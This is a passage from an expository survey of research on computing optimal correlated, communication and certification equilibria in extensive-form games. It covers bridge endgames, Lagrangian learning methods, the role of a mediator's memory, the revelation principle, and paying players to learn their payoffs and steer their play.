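The same column generation method can find the best strategy for a team that agrees on a plan before play but can't communicate afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the end of a bridge hand, when each player has three cards left. Two defenders play as a team against the declarer, who also plays the dummy, a fourth hand that lies face up. The dummy's cards are the same in every deal, and the other nine cards can be dealt in 1,680 ways.

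Many bridge programs analyse a position as if every card were face up, which bridge players call double-dummy analysis. This endgame is worth 0.658 tricks with all cards visible and about 0.573 with them hidden. The difference of 0.085 tricks is fairly large when only three tricks remain, so double-dummy analysis gives the wrong value even this late in the hand. But each value is for optimal play in a different game, so the difference doesn't measure how many tricks a double-dummy program would lose in practice.

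Hidden cards also make the endgame much harder to solve, although the game tree is the same size as with visible cards. With the cards visible, a DAG-based learning method for teams took 0.39 seconds and two-sided column generation took just over a minute. With the cards hidden, the DAG-based method ran out of memory, one-sided column generation ran for more than six hours, and two-sided column generation reached the target precision in 53 minutes.

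### Learning the best equilibrium

Linear programs become slow and need a lot of memory in large games, and the strongest poker programs use learning instead. In each round of a learning algorithm, every player shifts towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies approach optimal play. In other games, the known procedures gave no control over which equilibrium they approached. Zhang and colleagues ended the conference version by asking whether learning could find an optimal equilibrium.

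Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, showed that it can. They replace the obedience constraints with a penalty, using a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; x}\;\; g^\top \xi \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \bigl(\xi^\top A_i x_i - b_i^\top \xi\bigr).$$

This is the pricing formula from column generation, with a single multiplier for all players. An imaginary opponent now chooses the deviations $x_i$ and the multiplier. If any player could gain by deviating, the opponent could make the penalty arbitrarily large, so the mediator has to choose a plan that players will obey, and it chooses the one with the highest objective value.

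Once $\lambda$ is fixed, this is a zero-sum game between the mediator and the opponent. Half the time, every player obeys and the mediator receives the objective plus a reward for the players' payoffs. The other half of the time, chance picks one player for the opponent to control, and the mediator loses in proportion to that player's payoff. The mediator doesn't know which of the two cases it is in. With the right weights, its average payoff is exactly the objective minus the penalty.

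In Chicken, the multiplier has to be at least 3/4, the same as the price above. If $\lambda = 1/2$, the mediator does best to recommend (6,6) every time. Welfare is 12 and each driver can gain 1 by going straight, so welfare minus the penalty is 11, more than the 10.5 from the best obedient plan. If $\lambda = 1$, recommending (6,6) gives only 10, so the obedient plan is better. Zhang and colleagues prove that every game has a finite threshold above which the penalised problem has the same solutions as the original one.

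The threshold is usually unknown, so the proof uses a multiplier that depends on the number of rounds, $T$. A larger multiplier leaves the players less to gain from deviating but makes the game harder to learn. With standard learning algorithms, the mediator's average strategy approaches the set of optimal equilibria at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the error bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. Algorithms that use a prediction of the next round's feedback improve the rate to $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Another algorithm achieves $T^{-1/4}$ for the mediator's final strategy instead of its average. These were the first learning algorithms proven to reach optimal equilibria.

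The learning happens in simulation before the real game, so the actual players don't need to learn. Zhang also connects this zero-sum game to team games like the bridge endgame, because a mediator that must keep its players' information separate is equivalent to a team whose members can't communicate. Fast algorithms for team games can therefore also be used to compute optimal correlated equilibria.

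Zhang and colleagues compared learning with linear programming on 23 games, with a limit of one hour and a target precision of 1% of the payoff range. Learning was usually faster, often by more than a factor of ten. In a Battleship game with 1.4 million nodes, it found an NFCCE in 2.7 seconds, while the linear program took 38 seconds. It found an EFCE in just under 11 minutes, but the linear program did not finish within the hour. The comparison favours learning somewhat, because each reported time is the fastest among the settings they tried.

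They also designed auctions, in which the mediator hears bids and decides who gets each item and what they pay. In a two-round auction between two bidders with limited budgets, the method found rules that make honest bidding optimal and raise more revenue than any second-price auction they tested. The mediator gives an item away 8% of the time, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier.

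A four-round auction was too large for tables of strategies, so Zhang and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning, with neural networks representing the strategies. Because neural networks handle the large penalties in the first formulation poorly, they guessed a target value for the objective, solved a game with small payoffs to test whether an equilibrium could reach it, and narrowed the guess by binary search. The resulting auction raised about 1.1, while no second-price auction raised more than 1. These figures are less certain than those for the smaller auction, because the neural networks only approximate how well a dishonest bidder could do.

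Even with learning, the computation in each round can grow exponentially with $k$ for an NFCCE, EFCCE or EFCE, because the mediator has imperfect recall. In the three-step ride-sharing game, both learning and the linear program ran out of time for all three kinds of equilibrium, although two-sided column generation had earlier found an EFCE in under seven minutes. When the mediator could receive messages from the drivers and remember them, learning solved the same game in four seconds.

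## Why does a mediator that remembers make the problem easier?

In the game built from a logic puzzle, a mediator that remembers the clause it hears doesn't have to fix every variable's value in advance. If the clause is "x or y", it can tell the first player to name y and the second to declare y true. It can treat every other clause separately, even one that needs y to be false. The players also do better. With the clauses "x" and "not-x", they win at most half the time under any fixed assignment, but every time with a mediator that remembers the clause.

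Zhang and Sandholm proved that memory makes the problem tractable in general. If the mediator can receive messages, remember them and pass information between players, a linear program finds the best equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Report, recommend, act

At each move in the game, the player whose turn it is sees their information set and sends the mediator a message. The mediator replies with a recommendation, which can depend on all the messages players have sent so far. The player then chooses an action, which may differ from the recommended one.

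In a communication equilibrium, which Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson introduced in 1986, players can send any message, including a false one, or stay silent. In a certification equilibrium, which Forges and Frédéric Koessler introduced in 2005, the messages a player can send depend on what the player knows, so some messages prove something about that knowledge. Zhang and Sandholm add the extreme case of full certification, where a player can only tell the truth or stay silent.

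A small example shows how much lying matters. Two drivers can each go to a job or wait. Each is equally likely to be near the job or far from it, and knows only their own distance. A driver who goes alone earns 8 if near and 2 if far. If both go, neither earns anything.

A mediator that cannot use one driver's distance when advising the other can do no better than always sending the same driver, which gives an average welfare of 5. Under full certification, both drivers report before either moves, and the mediator sends the nearer one, flipping a coin if they are equally close. At least one driver is near with probability $\tfrac34$, so average welfare is $\tfrac34 \times 8 + \tfrac14 \times 2 = 6.5$. A driver gains nothing by staying silent, because the mediator can respond by sending the other driver.

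This plan fails if the drivers can lie, because a far driver gets the job with probability 1/4 by being honest and 3/4 by claiming to be near. To remove the temptation, the mediator has to give a driver the same chance of getting the job whichever report they make. The reports are then useless, and welfare returns to 5.

### Why honest reports are enough

The mediator could in principle use any code or protocol, and there are far too many to search. The revelation principle narrows the search to direct protocols, in which players report their information honestly and follow the recommendations they get. Any outcome achievable with some protocol is also achievable with a direct one.

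The proof puts an assistant between each player and the original mediator. The player tells the assistant the truth, and the assistant sends the mediator whatever message the player would have sent under the original protocol. The assistant then recommends the action the player would have taken after receiving the mediator's reply. A player who could gain by lying to the assistant could have gained in the original protocol by sending the same messages directly.

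That last step can fail if some messages are unavailable to some players. Suppose players hold bronze, silver or gold grades and can exaggerate by at most one grade. Everyone wants a prize that the mediator would like to give only to silver and gold players. It can do this by rewarding only players who report "gold", since silver players can report it and bronze players can't. But a direct plan would have to reward an honest report of "silver", which bronze players can also make.

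The nested range condition rules out such cases. It requires that a player who can pretend to have some piece of information can also send every other message available to someone who really has it. The example violates this because a bronze player can claim to be silver but, unlike a silver player, cannot send the message "gold". Communication equilibria meet the condition because every player can send every message, and full-certification equilibria meet it because no player can pretend to have different information. Without the condition, Zhang and Sandholm can still compute the best direct equilibrium, but an indirect one might be better.

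### One liar at a time

The program works on a mediator-augmented game, much like the one for correlated equilibria, but each node now has to record what the players have told the mediator as well as what has really happened. If three players each had 100 possible false histories, a single position in the original game could need a million nodes.

But as before, the augmented game allows only one deviator, and the position determines the honest players' messages. The three players then need about 300 nodes per position. The construction also treats a message as silence if it contradicts the player's earlier messages and the advice they received. A player who falls silent gets no more recommendations.

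Let $|H|$ be the number of positions in the original tree, $|\Sigma|$ the number of pairings of an information set with an action, and $n$ the number of players. The linear program then has size

$$O(n\,|H|\,|\Sigma|).$$

This is roughly quadratic in the size of the game, because $|\Sigma|$ can grow in proportion to $|H|$. Under full certification, a deviator cannot invent a history, so each node only has to record where on the actual path the player stopped cooperating and what the mediator had recommended there. This shrinks $|\Sigma|$ to at most $bd$, the number of actions times the depth. For a tree with 10,000 positions, 2,000 pairings, three actions per move and a depth of 10, the bound drops from 20 million nodes to 300,000.

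### Taking the memory away

If we start with full certification and change only the mediator's memory, so that when it advises a player it remembers only its exchanges with that player, we get exactly the EFCE. A report then serves only to show the mediator which recommendation to give, and a player who goes silent has stopped following the mediator.

The players have the same payoffs and the same ways to deviate as before, but finding the best equilibrium has gone from polynomial time to NP-hard, so the hardness must come from the mediator's imperfect recall. The correlation DAG is unnecessary when the mediator has full memory. Imperfect recall doesn't always make the problem hard, though, since the best EFCE is also easy to find in two-player games without chance moves.

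Zhang and Sandholm use the same construction to define a family of equilibria that differ in three ways. The mediator remembers either everything or only its exchanges with the current player. Players can lie, can only withhold information, or have no choice because the mediator sees what they know. They can refuse to cooperate only before the game, before seeing each recommendation, or after seeing it. These options give 16 distinct combinations rather than 18, because the ability to lie makes no difference to a player who can refuse only before the game. The family includes the NFCCE, EFCCE and EFCE, in which the mediator remembers only its exchanges with the current player. Cases where the mediator sees the players' information directly belong to the study of persuasion, in which an informed party chooses what to reveal.

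### What memory and honesty are worth

Any plan available to a forgetful mediator is also available to one that remembers, so the best full-certification equilibrium is at least as good as the best EFCE. It is also at least as good as the best communication equilibrium, because taking away the players' ability to lie removes some of their ways to deviate. There is no such ranking between communication equilibria and EFCEs, and the experiments go both ways. Each cell gives the best welfare and the time needed to find it:

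| Game | Leaves | EFCE | Full certification | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheriff (S122) | 396 | 9.078 (0.04s) | 10.000 (0.08s) | 0.820 (0.85s) |
| Sheriff (S133) | 5,632 | 15.000 (2.46s) | 15.000 (1.78s) | 0.820 (17m 7s) |
| Battleship (B322) | 19,116 | −0.317 (5.83s) | −0.317 (0.28s) | out of memory |
| Ride-sharing (RS13) | 4,356 | 9.367 (12m 31s) | 9.622 (0.16s) | 9.592 (3m 9s) |
| Ride-sharing (RS23) | 4,096 | 10.791 (6m 35s) | 11.485 (0.19s) | 11.464 (7m 43s) |
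| Ride-sharing (RS14) | 229,888 | out of memory | 10.500 (2.34s) | out of memory |

In the smaller Sheriff game, letting players lie reduces welfare by more than nine-tenths, probably because it stops the mediator from using later advice to reward earlier obedience. Suppose the mediator tells the smuggler how much illegal cargo to load, and later which bribe the sheriff will accept. A smuggler who can't lie learns the bribe only by loading the advised amount, but one who can lie may load any amount, claim to have obeyed, and still learn it.

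In this game, every communication equilibrium then gives the players the same pair of payoffs, up to numerical precision. Every Nash equilibrium is a communication equilibrium in which the mediator does nothing, so the players would do just as well without a mediator.

In the ride-sharing games, each driver knows things that would help the mediator direct the other. In RS23, sharing this information raises welfare by 0.694 under full certification. Allowing the drivers to lie reduces that gain by only 0.021, so they seem to have little to gain from misleading the mediator. With the two drivers competing for one job, by contrast, lying cancelled the whole benefit.

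### Should applications stop using correlated equilibria?

Zhang and Sandholm argue that many applications of correlated equilibrium, such as ride-sharing, should use communication or certification equilibria instead. A rational mediator has no reason to forget what players tell it, and the best plan is, at least in theory, easier to compute when the mediator remembers.

For ride-sharing, I think the case for full certification is strong.

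A ride-sharing app can check where a driver is, although the driver can always log off. Full certification gave at least as much welfare as an EFCE in every test where both could be computed, and it was the only one of the three that could be computed for the largest ride-sharing game.

In Sheriff, welfare falls from 9.078 in an EFCE to 0.820 in a communication equilibrium. This is a reason to invest in verifying what players report, rather than to prefer a mediator that forgets. An EFCE also depends on players being unable to lie, because the mediator must give a player only the recommendation for the information set the player has really reached. If nobody can check this, a forgetful mediator can't beat 0.820 either, since a mediator with memory could copy any plan it used.

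Computing time is a more serious objection. A quadratic program is efficient in theory, but communication equilibria were often the hardest to compute in practice. In the larger Sheriff game, finding the best one took 17 minutes, while finding the best EFCE took under three seconds.

Some mediators also have a duty not to share what they know. A broker working for two competing firms may have to keep each firm's information from the other, and even a recommendation can reveal some of it. In the example with one job, a driver told to wait learns that the other driver is probably near. Zhang later described correlated equilibrium as mechanism design with privacy constraints, in which the mediator's forgetting represents a ban on leaking information between players. The EFCE is the right model for such a mediator, and its welfare is lower because it protects privacy. Players may also value their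 own privacy. If revealing information lowers their utility, an equilibrium with honest reports may not exist unless the mediator offers something in return.

Zhang also points out what he calls a major flaw in optimal communication equilibria. The constraints deter deviations only along paths that the plan uses. At an information set that play should never reach, a player is assumed to follow any advice, however irrational, so a plan can depend on threats that nobody would carry out. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that requiring rational play everywhere excludes no outcomes in Bayesian games, where players learn their private information and then act once. The flaw therefore matters for games with several moves.

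Zhang's proposed remedy builds on a result by Myerson. It first removes every action that no mediator could persuade a rational player to take, working backwards from the last moves and solving a linear program for each action. It then finds the best communication equilibrium of the remaining game. This still takes polynomial time, but Zhang expects it to be very slow.

### Paying the players

Payments give the mediator another way to make honesty and obedience worthwhile. In the example with one job, it could pay 1 to any driver who reports being far away. A far driver then gets 1.5 on average from either report, and a near driver still prefers to be honest. The mediator can again send the nearer driver. Welfare is 6.5 minus an average of 1 in payments, which leaves 5.5, compared with the 5 available without payments.

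In the smaller Sheriff game, payments raise the value of the best communication equilibrium from 0.820 to 42, after subtracting their cost. Part of this gain comes from better information, because Zhang and Sandholm assume that before paying a player, the mediator learns whether that player was honest. If the mediator always learns this and can pay enough, it can enforce any plan. It must also be able to commit to paying, or it would keep the money once the game was over. In the ride-sharing games, payments add nothing to the value of the best communication equilibrium wherever the program could be solved.

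All of this assumes that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who pays the players can learn their payoffs by watching them play a one-shot game repeatedly. The players can use any no-regret learning algorithm, which in the long run does about as well on average as the best single action would have.

The payer keeps total payments across actions fixed and, in each round, shifts money away from whatever the player chose. Suppose action A is worth 0.8 to a player and B is worth 0.2. The average payments approach 0.7 for A and 1.3 for B, which make both actions worth 1.5. The difference between the payments, 0.6, equals the difference in the player's own payoffs. Raising the payment for an action until the player switches to it is less reliable, because learners respond to their whole history and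 a switch may come long after the payment that justified it.

With several players, the payer studies one at a time. It signals an action to each of the others and pays them enough to play it, then repeats this for every combination of their actions. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of action combinations, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. The payer can learn how a player's payoffs differ between that player's actions, which is all it needs to work out which plans the player will follow. It can't learn the absolute payoffs, because adding a bonus that doesn't depend on the player's own action leaves their behaviour unchanged.

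The payer can then compute the best correlated equilibrium with payments, which maximises its objective minus what it pays out. In Chicken, a payer who cares only about welfare should pay nothing, because the price of 3/4 found earlier means that spending 1 to relax a driver's obedience constraint raises welfare by only 0.75. But if (6,6) were worth another 5 to the payer, it should pay each driver 1 to swerve every time, for a net value of 15, compared with 13 without payments.

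After learning the payoffs, the payer recommends this plan and adds a small bonus to cover any remaining error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the payer's average result over $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a polynomial in the number of action combinations times $T^{-1/4}$. They also show that even a payer who knew every payoff from the start could not guarantee a better long-run average against all no-regret learners.

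Their method covers only one-shot games. In a game tree, the payer may see only the path that play took, not what players would have done elsewhere. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to extensive-form games in which the payer sees only the final outcome of each play. Over $T$ rounds, its algorithm steers players towards the best EFCE for the payer, with a shortfall that shrinks at about $T^{-1/4}$. The bound on average payments shrinks at about $T^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes roughly 256 times as many rounds.
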